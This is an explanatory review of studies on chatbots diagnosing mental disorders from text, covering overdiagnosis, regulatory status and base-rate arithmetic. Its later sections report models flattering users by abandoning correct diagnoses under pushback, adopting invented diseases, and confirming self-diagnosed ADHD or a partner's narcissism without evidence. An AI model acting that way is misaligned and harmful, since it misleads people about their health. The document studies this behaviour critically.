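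Models built for mental health text seem to rely on words related to depression. *Systematic Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reasoning and PHQ-9 Labeling for Depression Detection* (2025) tested three of them on tweets. They tended to classify a tweet as depressed if it contained such words and as not depressed otherwise. A user who writes "my depression" may therefore get a higher rating than one who describes the same experience without using the word.

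Fisher and colleagues excluded studies that used only social media, partly because such studies often use the same text both to define depression and to predict it. In *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2026) similarly criticise earlier reviews for including studies with weak labels.

Even if the labels were good, the same words might not mean the same thing for everyone. The Donders Institute's *The language of depression isn't universal* reports that researchers found five themes, including self-criticism and despair, that were associated with depression in White social media users' posts. None of the five was associated with depression among Black users, and the researchers found no other themes that were.

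### What a transcript leaves out

Clinicians notice how patients speak and move as well as what they say. Nine of the 100 AMDP symptoms, such as blunted emotion and restless movement, depend on observation. GPT-5.1 marked these as not assessable in 17 of 27 cases, and in the schizophrenia interview it got none of the nine right. In the psychosis-risk study, the model was also better at rating symptoms patients describe than those clinicians observe. It overrated disorganised thinking in the semi-structured interviews, perhaps because ordinary speech looks muddled when transcribed word for word.

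Adding a recording of the voice might help, but the evidence is weak. In *Fabla*, a study of about 70 people, those with more depressive symptoms used more first-person pronouns and negative words in spoken diaries, but these links were not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Typed diaries showed no significant link. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026) notes that many voice-based systems have reported accuracies above 90% but perform close to chance on new patients. Its experiments suggest that models partly learn to recognise speakers from their training recordings rather than signs of depression.

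How long a symptom has lasted is often missing too. The PHQ-9 covers the past two weeks, while a diary entry covers a day and a life story covers decades. "I haven't been sleeping" could mean three nights or most of the year.

Text may also reveal little about impairment. Li and colleagues' symptom interview included a question about whether the symptoms had caused serious distress or problems in important areas of life. People who write about feeling exhausted and worthless may not mention whether they still get to work or look after their children. A model that only reads the text has to guess, but a chatbot can ask how long the problem has lasted and what it has stopped the person from doing.

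## Naming a disorder from a description of symptoms

A severity score can be off by a few points and still be useful, but a diagnosis is a choice between categories. A model can correctly interpret every symptom a user mentions and still choose the wrong disorder, because diagnostic criteria include more than symptoms.

### What the criteria ask for

A person might write, "For the past month I've been exhausted, I can't concentrate, I sleep badly and nothing interests me any more." This message contains four of the nine symptoms of a major depressive episode, one short of the minimum. It gives their duration but not how much they interfere with daily life. Several DSM-5 diagnoses could fit, and the message lacks most of the information needed to tell them apart.

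| Diagnosis | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | At least five of the nine symptoms in the same two weeks, and no past mania or hypomania |
| Persistent depressive disorder | Low mood on most days for at least two years |
| Bipolar II disorder | A past hypomanic episode as well: at least four days of unusually high or irritable mood and energy |
| Adjustment disorder | Onset within three months of a stressful event, without the full criteria for another disorder |
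| Depression caused by a substance or medicine | Onset during or soon after use or withdrawal |
| Depression caused by a medical condition | An illness that produces such symptoms, such as an underactive thyroid |

Some disorders can occur together, so the decision includes how many to diagnose. The person may also be having a bad month and have no disorder.

People write about what bothers them now. Someone who felt wonderful and hardly slept for a week last spring may not think of that as a symptom, and people can't report a thyroid problem they don't know about. Song, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *MENTALBENCH*, cite research on lung cancer and emergency patients to argue that people describe their main complaint and leave out the rest. No one seems to have counted how often real messages to chatbots include the facts in the table.

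### Right diagnoses with wrong ones added

Vignettes, which are case descriptions written for teaching, supply most of these facts. Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance for psychiatric reasoning*, compared three models' diagnoses of vignettes from a casebook for the current edition of the DSM with the casebook's own diagnoses. The best model, GPT-4o, found 76.7% of the casebook's diagnoses when asked directly, but only 40.4% of the diagnoses it gave were correct.

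The researchers then had the models work through decision trees from a DSM handbook on telling disorders apart. According to Dolan (2026), in *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions*, the researchers turned each tree into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a symptom had lasted a certain time. The model answered them from the vignette, and its answers determined which branch came next. The researchers used some of the 93 vignettes to refine the questions and the rest for testing. They had to refine the questions because the models misread some clinical terms, for example confusing substance use with the side effects of medicines.

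With the trees, GPT-4o's PPV rose to 65.3% and its sensitivity fell to 70.9%. If each method's percentages applied to a whole pool of cases with 100 assigned diagnoses, the model would find 77 of them and add about 113 wrong ones when asked directly. With the trees, it would find 71 and add about 38 wrong ones. The drop in sensitivity was statistically significant in four of the six experiments, but not for GPT-4o.

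A model asked only to name disorders can easily list one that fits only some of the symptoms. A decision tree rules out that disorder as soon as a required feature is missing. But the method depends on the vignette containing the answers to the tree's questions. The message about exhaustion leaves many of them unanswered, so a chatbot would have to ask the user.

### Reasoning and elimination

Overdiagnosis was less severe in newer models. In *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models*, Sarma (2026) tested four models from 2025 on 106 vignettes from the same book. Two of them, o3-pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were reasoning models, which generate intermediate text before they answer. The other two answered directly.

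Each model first listed its diagnoses. The researchers then took the list two diagnoses at a time and asked the model whether the patient needed both or whether one better explained the symptoms of the other. If the model kept only one, the other was dropped. Major depressive disorder and adjustment disorder are a typical pair, because the DSM-5 rules out adjustment disorder when another disorder accounts for the symptoms. The casebook gives 163 diagnoses in total.

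| Model | Asked directly: correct / wrong | After elimination: correct / wrong | PPV before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 124 / 133 | 121 / 79 | .53, .63 |
| GPT-4.1 | 125 / 108 | 120 / 72 | .57, .64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 127 / 86 | 121 / 67 | .63, .67 |
| o3-pro (reasoning) | 135 / 48 | 126 / 40 | .76, .78 |

(The PPVs are averages over vignettes, so they differ slightly from what the counts give.)

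The reasoning models gave far fewer wrong diagnoses and slightly more correct ones. Working through the criteria first may let a model rule out diagnoses before it lists them. But the study compared different models, not the same model with and without reasoning, so other differences between the models may explain some of the gain.

Elimination helped most with lists that contained the most wrong diagnoses. It removed 54 wrong diagnoses and only three correct ones from Gemini 2.5 Flash's lists. It removed eight wrong and nine correct ones from o3-pro's lists, which is hardly any benefit. Sarma still concludes that the step improves PPV even for reasoning models, and the benefit did not differ significantly between reasoning and non-reasoning models.

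The published elimination prompt may explain this. It contains the names of the two diagnoses but not the case, and according to the study, every prompt was sent without earlier context. If the model didn't see the case again, it could only judge which disorders usually explain each other. That would catch a textbook mistake but could also remove a second disorder the patient really had.

Elimination also stops when one diagnosis is left, so it can never lead to the conclusion that a person has no disorder. Only one vignette tested whether models would reach that conclusion on their own. Its author had assigned no diagnosis, but every model named at least one disorder.

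That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the prompt told the models that the patient had one or more psychiatric diagnoses. The right answer, that there was no psychiatric diagnosis, would have contradicted the prompt. A user who asks "Which disorder do I have?" also assumes there is a disorder, without naming one. But a single case can't show how often a model would diagnose a healthy person.

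Models have improved since. Fong, Carollo and Dal Maso (2026) gave 46 psychiatric cases to GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.1, and two clinical psychologists rated how close each answer came to the reference diagnosis. GPT-5.1 did significantly better, and its accuracy stayed high with both full vignettes and outlines, and with different wordings of the request. In their abstract, the researchers describe agreement on GPT-5.1's diagnoses as almost perfect, but they apparently mean that the two psychologists agreed with each other, not that the model agreed with the reference. Every case had a diagnosis, so this study didn't include healthy people either.

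### How many diagnoses to give

MentalBench tests a model's knowledge of the diagnostic criteria separately from its decision about how many diagnoses to give. Song and colleagues wrote out the DSM-5 rules for 23 disorders with psychiatrists' help, then used three language models to turn them into 24,750 short case descriptions. The cases don't describe real patients, but the rules determine the right answers. For each case, the tested models chose from four disorders.

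| Type of case | Correct answer | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chart that meets all the criteria | One disorder | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Patient's own account, with core symptoms only | One disorder | 90% | 91% | 88% |
| Patient's account that fits two disorders | Both | 22% | 15% | 35% |
| The same, with a detail that settles it | One disorder | 70% | 75% | 60% |

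These three models' performance fell by only three to six points when they read patients' accounts instead of charts, although Song and colleagues write that performance collapses under that change. Choosing a disorder from a list is easier than naming one for a user who hasn't supplied a list.

A more serious problem is that the patients' accounts deliberately contain too few symptoms for a diagnosis, yet the test still counts the disorder as the right answer. For major depressive disorder, for example, an account includes three symptoms instead of the required five. The models can't choose "no disorder" or "not enough information". A clinician who heard three of the nine symptoms would ask about the other six. A chatbot that responded to real messages in the way this test rewards would diagnose people who don't meet the criteria.

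The last two rows of the table cover unresolved cases, where the account fitted two disorders and a model had to name both, and resolved cases, where an added detail ruled one out. The commercial models mostly named only one disorder in the unresolved cases. Many open models did badly on the resolved cases, usually because they still named a disorder that the added detail had ruled out. Gemma 3 27B, for example, got 53% of the unresolved cases right but only 9% of the resolved ones. When the prompt said that only one answer was correct, all the models tested did well on the resolved cases.

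So the models could often tell the two disorders apart, but the number they named depended on the prompt. Similarly, a user who asks "What disorder do I have?" may get a single answer, while one who asks "What could this be?" may get a list, regardless of how many disorders the evidence supports.

Many of the remaining errors involved the requirements that users tend to leave out. Models struggled to recognise persistent depressive disorder, and Song and colleagues think this is probably because the models failed to apply the duration rule. The models also confused major depressive disorder with adjustment disorder and with bipolar disorder. They mixed up schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder and bipolar disorder with psychotic features, which differ in how the psychosis and the mood episodes overlap in time.

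### Records that a psychiatrist has already written

Real patients are harder to diagnose than cases built from rules. In *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave three models the admission notes of 9,923 inpatients from six psychiatric centres in China. They asked each model for the most likely diagnosis and compared it with the discharge diagnosis. GPT-4 matched the discharge diagnosis exactly for 71.7% of patients and came close for another 16.3%, for example by naming a mood disorder without specifying the type of episode. The other two models, GPT-3.5 and the Chinese GLM-4-Plus, matched it exactly for about 69%.

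The patients were real, but the models read clinical notes rather than anything like a patient's own message. A psychiatrist had already asked the questions, followed up on vague answers and decided what was relevant. The notes included a mental state examination, which covers appearance, mood, thinking and insight. They could also record absences that a patient would hardly think to mention, such as having no history of mania.

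A description written in clinical language already contains part of the diagnosis. A patient might say, "I got loads done in March and didn't need much sleep." If a psychiatrist asks about it and writes "one week of elevated mood with decreased need for sleep", the model gets the duration and the symptoms in nearly the words of the DSM. The model would have to infer from the patient's own sentence that a productive month might be a symptom.

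The psychiatrists probably also had a diagnosis in mind as they wrote. Sun and colleagues removed the diagnosis from the notes but left in the names of medicines. Lithium suggests bipolar disorder and clozapine suggests schizophrenia, so a model could sometimes infer the diagnosis from the treatment. The researchers checked a subset of cases and judged that this probably had a limited effect.

They also left out 2,896 of the 12,819 patients they first considered, because the records were incomplete or the diagnosis was unclear. Some of these patients were presumably among the hardest to diagnose. No clinicians diagnosed patients from the same notes, so it is unclear whether 71.7% is good.

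GPT-4's exact-match rate ranged from 61% for patients under 18 to 79% for those aged 60 or over. The researchers suggest this is because older patients have more stable symptoms, longer histories and fuller records. If so, a teenager describing a first episode to a chatbot is particularly hard to diagnose.

### A system that asks questions

A chatbot can ask for information that a description of symptoms leaves out. In *WiseMind*, Wu, Wan and colleagues (2025) built a system in which one model follows a map of the DSM-5 criteria to decide what to find out next, and another turns this into a sympathetic question. The system interviewed simulated patients with depressive, bipolar or anxiety disorders and named the correct disorder in 85.6% of cases, compared with 31.6% for a single model without the map.

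That 31.6% is far below GPT-4o's results on vignettes, but the tasks differ. The single model had to choose one exact diagnosis from many narrow ones, and random guessing would have been right less than 5% of the time. It also had to get its information from a conversation.

Most of the improvement came from the map, which raised a single model's accuracy to 70.7%. When Wu and colleagues removed the system's option to ask follow-up questions for more detail, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 55.5%. Without the option to deal with contradictory answers, it was 49.8%.

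The 85.6% accuracy figure rests on less evidence than the abstract suggests. The abstract mentions 1,206 simulated conversations and 180 "real user sessions", but the figure comes only from the simulated ones. In those user sessions, six evaluators with computing backgrounds played patients, retelling written biographies in their own words, and rated how helpful and empathetic the system was.

The figure also seems to be based on far fewer than 1,206 cases. The system's reported accuracy was 87.5% for depression, 93.3% for bipolar disorder and 76% for anxiety, an average of 85.6%. The test covered 24, 15 and 25 diagnoses in these groups, and the percentages match 21 of 24, 14 of 15 and 19 of 25. The width of the published margins of error also fits a total of about 64 cases.

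The simulated patients and the map the system used to question them were both built from DSM-5 criteria. Real people may answer a question about the past two weeks by talking about last year, or not know whether their drinking began before their low mood. For comparison, the researchers put clinicians' accuracy at 86%, a figure from earlier studies of other patients. WiseMind shows that asking questions in a good order helps a model considerably, but not how well the model would diagnose real patients.

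### What a positive verdict is worth

Suppose a chatbot had a sensitivity and a specificity of .80 for some disorder. Its PPV then follows from the base rate:

PPV = sensitivity × base rate / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The fraction divides the share of people who are correctly told they have the disorder by the share who are told they have it, correctly or not. Here are the results for 1,000 people at three base rates.

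| Base rate | People with the disorder | Correct positive verdicts | False positive verdicts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 25% | 250 | 200 | 150 | 57% |
| 5% | 50 | 40 | 190 | 17% |

If half the people have the disorder, a positive verdict is right 80% of the time. If one in twenty has it, a positive verdict is right about 17% of the time, because among 1,000 people, the 950 without the disorder produce many more false positives than the 50 with it produce true positives. A positive verdict still raises the probability of the disorder from 5% to 17%, and a negative verdict would be right about 99% of the time. For positive verdicts to be right 80% of the time at this base rate, the chatbot would need a specificity of about 99% with the same sensitivity.

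When a condition is rare, most positive diagnoses can be wrong even if specificity is very high. The Chinese hospital study included only eight patients with autism or a related developmental disorder. GPT-4 identified all eight, but its PPV for this category was 31%, which implies that it also gave such a diagnosis to about 18 other patients, despite a specificity of 99.8%. The researchers found that most of the 18 had behavioural disorders that begin in childhood, a category that includes ADHD.

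The base rate among chatbot users is unknown but probably higher than among the general public. Users who ask about a disorder they don't have often ask because they have some of its symptoms. The disorder is harder to rule out in them than in people who feel fine, so specificity may be lower, which would offset some of the advantage of the higher base rate.

An open-ended question creates a further problem because the chatbot can check for many disorders at once. Suppose it checks for ten, with a specificity of 95% for each, and its errors are independent. A healthy person then has a 60% chance (.95 to the tenth power) of receiving no diagnosis and a 40% chance of being told they have at least one disorder. Errors for similar disorders tend to occur together, which would lower the 40%, but a chatbot may also check for more than ten disorders, which would raise it.

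The PPVs from the vignette studies are the share of the model's diagnoses that were correct, so they don't give a user's chance of being ill. If a patient has depression and the model names depression and an anxiety disorder, the PPV for that vignette is 50%, even though the model was right that the person was ill. More importantly, 105 of the 106 vignettes in the second Sarma study described someone with a disorder. That leaves too few healthy people to estimate specificity, which is needed to calculate the PPV for another group.

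A model's diagnoses could be correct much less often if most of the people it assessed were healthy. When asked directly, o3-pro gave 183 diagnoses, of which 135 (74%) were correct. Suppose about 2,000 healthy people were added, so that only one person in twenty had a disorder. If the model gave one in five of the healthy people a single wrong diagnosis, that would add about 400 errors, and only 23% of all its diagnoses would be correct. The one-in-five rate is invented because nobody measured it, and it can't be calculated from MentalBench, the hospital study or WiseMind, since all their cases have a disorder. Sarma gives self-diagnosing internet users as an example of people to whom the findings may not apply.

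### What US regulators have authorised

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to diagnose or treat a disease as a medical device, with some exceptions. FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) reports that the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by November 2025, none of them for mental health. The agency had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices that don't use AI.

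FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) states more narrowly that no authorised device uses generative AI for a mental health condition. It also mentions authorised aids for assessing ADHD and diagnosing autism. Some of the autism aids use AI. Moen (2026), in *can a chatbot diagnose you?*, a page published by an app maker, counts six of them on FDA's list of AI-enabled devices. The executive summary defines mental illness to include autism, so its broader statement is hard to reconcile with that list.

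The autism aids are prescription tools for clinicians, and none is a chatbot. One, made by Cognoa, can return no result. This happened for 68% of the 425 children in its main study, according to FDA documents cited by Moen. For the rest, its sensitivity was 98% and its specificity was 79%. None of the language models in the vignette studies had an equivalent option.

The FDA's list had grown to 1,614 authorisations by September 2026, but Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, found that it still included no generative AI product for a mental health condition.

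At the November 2025 meeting, FDA asked its advisers about a hypothetical device that anyone could buy to diagnose and treat depression without a clinician. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records that the advisers thought it would help if the device could confirm that the user already had a diagnosed depressive disorder. Even for a prescribed treatment device, they wanted the clinician to check first for causes such as substance use or a metabolic condition. In a passage of the brief summary that Moen quotes, the advisers also listed ruling out other conditions, assessing severity and detecting suicidal thoughts as "tasks current AI systems cannot reliably perform".

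The committee's chair said the meeting was not about the widely available AI tools that most people use. According to Moen, guidance that FDA revised in January 2026 treats software as a device if it gives recommendations to patients rather than professionals. But the legal definition depends on a product's intended use, and people can ask a general-purpose chatbot for a diagnosis whether or not its maker intends that. The lack of an authorised product means that FDA has not found any chatbot's psychiatric diagnoses accurate enough to approve, but chatbots can still give them.

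FDA has eased its rules for mental health software in one way, through a pilot programme called TEMPO. FDA intends not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before marketing, for the devices it selects. The conditions it lists for the pilot include depression and anxiety. MedTech Dive reported that the first two mental health companies to join were Limbic and SonderMind. Both companies' products are for treatment, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*. Limbic's is an AI voice agent that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy, and SonderMind's is an app for adults with moderate depression or anxiety, to be used alongside therapy or medication.

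## When the user supplies the diagnosis

Models tend to name too many disorders even when nobody suggests one. Many users suggest a disorder to the chatbot after taking an online test or recognising themselves in videos about ADHD.

### How the label gets into the answer

Someone who asks "How do I tell my boss about my bipolar disorder?" takes the diagnosis for granted, and a model that goes straight to advice about the boss leaves it unquestioned. That is reasonable if a psychiatrist made the diagnosis, but the question doesn't show whether one did. *What's Up, Doc?* found that leading questions were common in real health conversations, although it looked at requests for treatments, not self-diagnoses.

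Other users describe symptoms but choose the ones that fit the disorder they suspect. Suppose someone reads a list of the 18 symptoms of ADHD and tells a chatbot about the five that fit them best. Suppose also that each symptom occurs in 80% of people with ADHD and in 40% of people without it who wonder whether they have it. Assume the symptoms occur independently within each group. If a clinician picked five symptoms at random and the person had all five, the odds of ADHD would double five times, raising a 10% chance to 78%.

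The user's own list is much weaker evidence. About 91% of people without ADHD could find at least five symptoms that fit, and so could nearly everyone with it, so the list raises the chance of ADHD only from 10% to 11%. A model that treats the five symptoms as a fair sample will greatly overestimate that chance, even if it has no tendency to agree with users. It could avoid this mistake by asking about the other 13 symptoms.

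When the model gives a different answer, some users reject it and repeat their own diagnosis, often without adding anything about their symptoms.

Giving way to such a user is a typical case of sycophancy, a model's tendency to move toward what the user believes or wants at the expense of accuracy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an answer is sycophantic only if three conditions hold: the user signals a belief or preference, the model shifts toward it, and the shift makes the answer worse, for example by leaving out alternatives. Accepting an unfounded premise makes an answer worse, but expressing sympathy or revising a judgment in response to good evidence doesn't in itself. By this definition, a model misled by a selective list of symptoms isn't necessarily sycophantic, because it may be responding to the bad evidence rather than to what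 the user believes or wants.

Researchers' measures of sycophancy don't always match. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, identified five approaches, such as stating the user's background in the prompt or asking the model "Are you sure?". None of the studies they reviewed measured whether people found the answers sycophantic.

### Why training can reward agreement

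Developers train chatbots partly by asking people which of two answers to the same message they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these preferences, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, cite evidence that both people and reward models give higher ratings to answers that affirm the user. The training therefore rewards agreement even when the user is wrong.

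Even a slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose that people choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time when nothing else differs. In the standard statistical model of such choices, the agreeing answer earns a reward that is higher by ln(.55/.45), or about 0.2. If the training then finds the best possible solution,

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(reward difference / β)

where β sets how strongly the training penalises departures from the chatbot's original behaviour. With β at 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4. A chatbot that used to agree half the time would now agree 88% of the time. Real training doesn't reach the best possible solution, and other parts of the reward may favour accuracy, so this example only shows how a small bias can grow.

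*When AI Colludes* cites evidence that sycophancy increases in long conversations and with personalisation, so a chatbot that remembers months of talk about ADHD might be more likely to agree that the user has it. Models also make assumptions about what a user wants. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) has models state these assumptions, for example by rating how much a user wants validation and how much they want an objective opinion.

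Shapira and colleagues argue that the usual explanation overstates the role of approval. They took multiple-choice questions that four recent models could answer correctly and added a claim in favour of a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert, than when it came from the user. It also made little difference whether the models were told that the user or only an independent grader would see their answer.

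On this view, a model treats the user's belief as information and gives it too much weight. The two explanations are compatible, since a model that learned to agree because people liked agreement might still agree when there is nobody to please.

### A patient who won't accept the diagnosis

In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested how nine models respond when a user insists. They took 1,391 cases from medical exam questions and published case reports, rewrote them in the first person and asked each model for its five most likely diagnoses. Another model then played the patient and argued for a particular belief in three further messages, without adding or changing any symptoms or test results.

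The patient's belief could be correct, or it could be wrong in one of four ways:

- a plausible alternative, taken from the wrong answers to the original question
- a real disease unrelated to the case
- a problem with an organ that the disease doesn't affect
- an invented disease, such as "Avernex syndrome".

The patient also had one of four characters. One was anxious and had read about the disease online, one wanted to avoid a frightening diagnosis, and one had asked other chatbots. The fourth had been ill for a long time, felt dismissed by doctors and claimed to have a rare disease.

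On average, the models switched their leading diagnosis to the patient's false belief in 23.2% of conversations. This average excludes beliefs about organs, which don't name a disease that a model could diagnose. The rate was 32.1% when the belief was a plausible alternative diagnosis. The patient who claimed a rare disease was the most persuasive, with a rate of 43.0%, compared with 12.6% to 21.9% for the other three patients.

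Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna did best. Claude adopted plausible alternatives in 10.7% of conversations and made-up diseases in none. GPT-5.6 Luna adopted plausible alternatives in 15.7% and made-up diseases in 2.8%. Manoranjan and colleagues chose these two models because they were the free versions of the two most widely used chatbots.

An open model, Gemma 3 27B, accepted invented diseases in half of its conversations. In one of them, a 60-year-old who had worked in glass manufacturing for 20 years described breathlessness and a chest X-ray typical of silicosis. Gemma correctly ranked silicosis first, with the maximum confidence of 5. The patient replied that this diagnosis would destroy their life and asked whether it could be "Vorliera syndrome", which doesn't exist. Gemma immediately moved Vorliera syndrome to the top of its list, and by the end of the conversation its confidence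 in silicosis had fallen to 2.

Gemma wrote "Vorliera Syndrome (Hypersensitivity Pneumonitis)", attaching the patient's word to a real lung disease. Manoranjan and colleagues count this as adopting the invented disease. If they hadn't counted answers with such descriptions, Gemma's rate on the exam cases would have been 17.8 percentage points lower. In some of these answers, Gemma may therefore have wrongly diagnosed a real disease and used the patient's name for it, which would still mislead the patient.

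Medical training made Gemma more stable. MedGemma, a version trained further on medical material, changed its leading diagnosis in 48.3% of conversations about plausible alternatives, compared with 79.2% for Gemma. It still adopted invented diseases in 26.2% of cases. Size also helped. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters changed its diagnosis in 65.2% of the conversations about plausible alternatives, compared with 80.2% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. But Qwen3.5, with only 9 billion parameters, changed its diagnosis in 39.9%, so size mattered less than model family.

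Giving in made even the best models less accurate. On the exam cases, Claude's leading diagnosis was correct 60.3% of the time before the patient objected and 48.9% of the time after three messages in favour of a plausible alternative.

### Disagreement without a diagnosis

Models often gave up their diagnosis without adopting the patient's. When the patient proposed a plausible alternative, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations but adopted the patient's in only 15.7%. In the other conversations where it changed, it moved to a diagnosis that neither it nor the patient had put first.

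To find out how much of this came from disagreement alone, Manoranjan and colleagues added two patients with no theory of their own. One accepted the diagnosis and asked practical questions. The other had a vague feeling that something was wrong and kept asking whether the model was sure. The table gives the share of conversations in which the leading diagnosis changed.

| Model | Patient accepts the diagnosis | Patient argues for a plausible alternative | Patient only disagrees |
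|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7.9% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20.2% | 41.5% | 63.3% |
| MedGemma 27B | 4.7% | 48.3% | 40.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.2% | 79.2% | 91.5% |
| Average of all nine models | 16.3% | 53.0% | 65.0% |

Vague doubt disrupted most models more than an argument for a particular disease did. This may be because a model can evaluate and reject a disease the patient names, but has to find another candidate when the patient only expresses doubt. In some conversations, the model's first diagnosis may also have matched the patient's false belief, so the patient's argument gave less reason to change it.

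Manoranjan and colleagues' results suggest that models respond to both the patient's pushback and the patient's belief, though the researchers conclude that models respond to the pushback rather than the belief. Eight of the nine models adopted plausible alternatives more often than invented diseases, and eight adopted correct beliefs more often than any kind of false one. Most of the changes came after the patient's first objection, so a single "Are you sure?" may be enough to get a different diagnosis, which the user may mistake for a considered second opinion.

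These were general medical cases, and the study gives no separate results for psychiatry or any other specialty. The patients were simulated, and their descriptions contained more clinical detail than most people would give. The researchers also turned off the models' reasoning modes. Leaving them on might have made the models more stable, or only better at justifying the patient's belief.

The 23.2% can't be applied to mental health, because sycophancy depends heavily on the question. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) tested 500 medical questions and found more variation between questions than between models. The sycophancy rate was 16.6% for questions about how common a disease is and who is at risk, but between 1.8% and 5.5% for the other four categories. Models might be easier to talk out of psychiatric diagnoses, since there is usually no X-ray or blood test to support them, but the study didn't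 test this.

### Self-diagnosed ADHD

Direct tests with psychiatric self-diagnoses are rare. The clearest example, *When conviction outpaces evidence* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2026), uses 24 scenarios in which an adult describes problems with attention. Further facts made ADHD more plausible in eight scenarios, remained insufficient in another eight, and pointed to another explanation, such as poor sleep or anxiety, in the last eight.

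Each scenario had two versions with the same opening message. In one, the user then gave clinical facts, such as whether the problems began in childhood. In the other, the user only became more convinced of having ADHD. The researchers sent the messages to ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao, and two raters judged whether each of the 1,440 answers expressed more certainty than the facts supported.

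| Message | What the increasingly convinced user adds | Too certain, convinced user | Too certain, user who gives facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attention problems (the same in both versions) | 9.7% | 9.0% |
| 2 | A positive online screening test | 13.9% | 8.3% |
| 3 | Recognising themselves in ADHD content | 20.1% | 9.0% |
| 4 | Stronger belief that they have ADHD | 29.2% | 9.7% |
| 5 | A request to confirm ADHD without an assessment | 38.2% | 11.8% |

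The rate had tripled by the fourth message, before the user asked for confirmation. Over all five messages, the rate was 15.0% for ChatGPT, 20.8% for Gemini and 30.8% for Doubao. When users gave facts instead, the models mostly adjusted their answers correctly. They typically treated ADHD as less likely when the facts supported another explanation.

The results for the final message are inconsistent, however. Qin and colleagues classify 48 of the 144 answers to the convinced user as unsupported confirmations of ADHD, but by their figures for each chatbot, 120 of the same 144 answers stayed within appropriate limits. At least 24 answers must be in both groups, so it is unclear how often the chatbots confirmed ADHD without support when the user pressed for a diagnosis.

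The two versions also differed in more than conviction. By the last message, the convinced user had written an average of 106 words and mentioned ADHD six times, compared with 67 words and about one mention for the user who gave facts, so some of the effect may come from repeating the word. The positive screening test is also weak evidence for ADHD, although the researchers allowed for this when they decided how certain an answer could be.

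The study didn't test what happens when a user argues with the chatbot. Each message went into a new chat with the user's earlier messages but without the chatbot's earlier answers, so the user became more certain without responding to the chatbot. In a real conversation, the user and the chatbot could each make the other more certain.

Comparable tests for self-diagnosed autism, depression, bipolar disorder or personality disorders are hard to find. Even research on self-diagnosis may not test whether a model accepts a user's claim to have a condition. For example, Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis*, had GPT-4o match sentences describing ADHD symptoms with women, men or an unrelated word, which can reveal stereotypes about who has ADHD.

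### Labels for partners and relatives

Some users ask about someone else, such as a partner they believe is a narcissist. The model then gets one side of a conflict, and the person described can't add to it or correct it. The label probably comes from the user in most such conversations, because models rarely diagnose narcissistic personality disorder themselves, at least from people's accounts of their own lives (*Patterns vs. Patients*, 2025).

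*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI can weaken people's own judgement, gives the example of a user who thinks that her husband is a "covert narcissist" and is poisoning her. Over more than 40 messages, the AI calls the pattern consistent with narcissism and encourages her to leave at once, without checking anything. A possible poisoning is a good reason to get help quickly whether or not the husband has a personality disorder, and the AI had no way to establish that he does. The example doesn't show how common the problem is.

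*Curbside Chatbots* (2026) comes close to a systematic test. In one of its prompts, a user says that their couples therapist thinks the husband has narcissistic personality disorder, and that this "honestly" fits. But the study examines which treatments chatbots recommend, and the prompt presents the diagnosis as already made, so it doesn't test whether chatbots would question a label that a user had come up with alone.

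### What a self-diagnosis is worth as evidence

People know things about themselves that they don't put into a message, so a model shouldn't ignore what they believe. Suppose 1,000 people write descriptions that give them a 10% chance of having some condition, and that 60% of the people with the condition believe they have it, as do 30% of the people without it. Then 330 people believe they have it, 60 of the 100 with the condition and 270 of the 900 without it. The chance that one of these 330 people has the condition is about 18%, rather than 10%.

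An increase from 10% to 18% is a good reason to ask more questions, but it is far from enough to confirm the diagnosis. To raise the chance to 80%, the belief would have to be 36 times as common among people with the condition as among people without it. Adult ADHD screening tests don't do much better. According to published data cited by Qin and colleagues, about 12% to 22% of primary care patients who screen positive on one such test have ADHD.

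The calculation assumes that the user's belief is based on something they haven't mentioned. If it is based only on the symptoms in the message, the model's estimate already reflects them and should stay at 10%. Repeating the belief adds no new evidence either, yet a model that doubled the odds each time the user stated it would reach 47% after three messages.

Even weak evidence can change which diagnosis a model ranks first. Suppose a model puts depression at 45%, bipolar disorder at 35% and everything else at 20%. If the user believes it is bipolar disorder and this belief doubles the weight of that diagnosis, bipolar disorder rises to 52% and depression falls to 33%. Manoranjan and colleagues count every such switch as sycophancy, so their rate for plausible alternatives may include some sensible switches, though the same argument does not justify switching to an invented disease.

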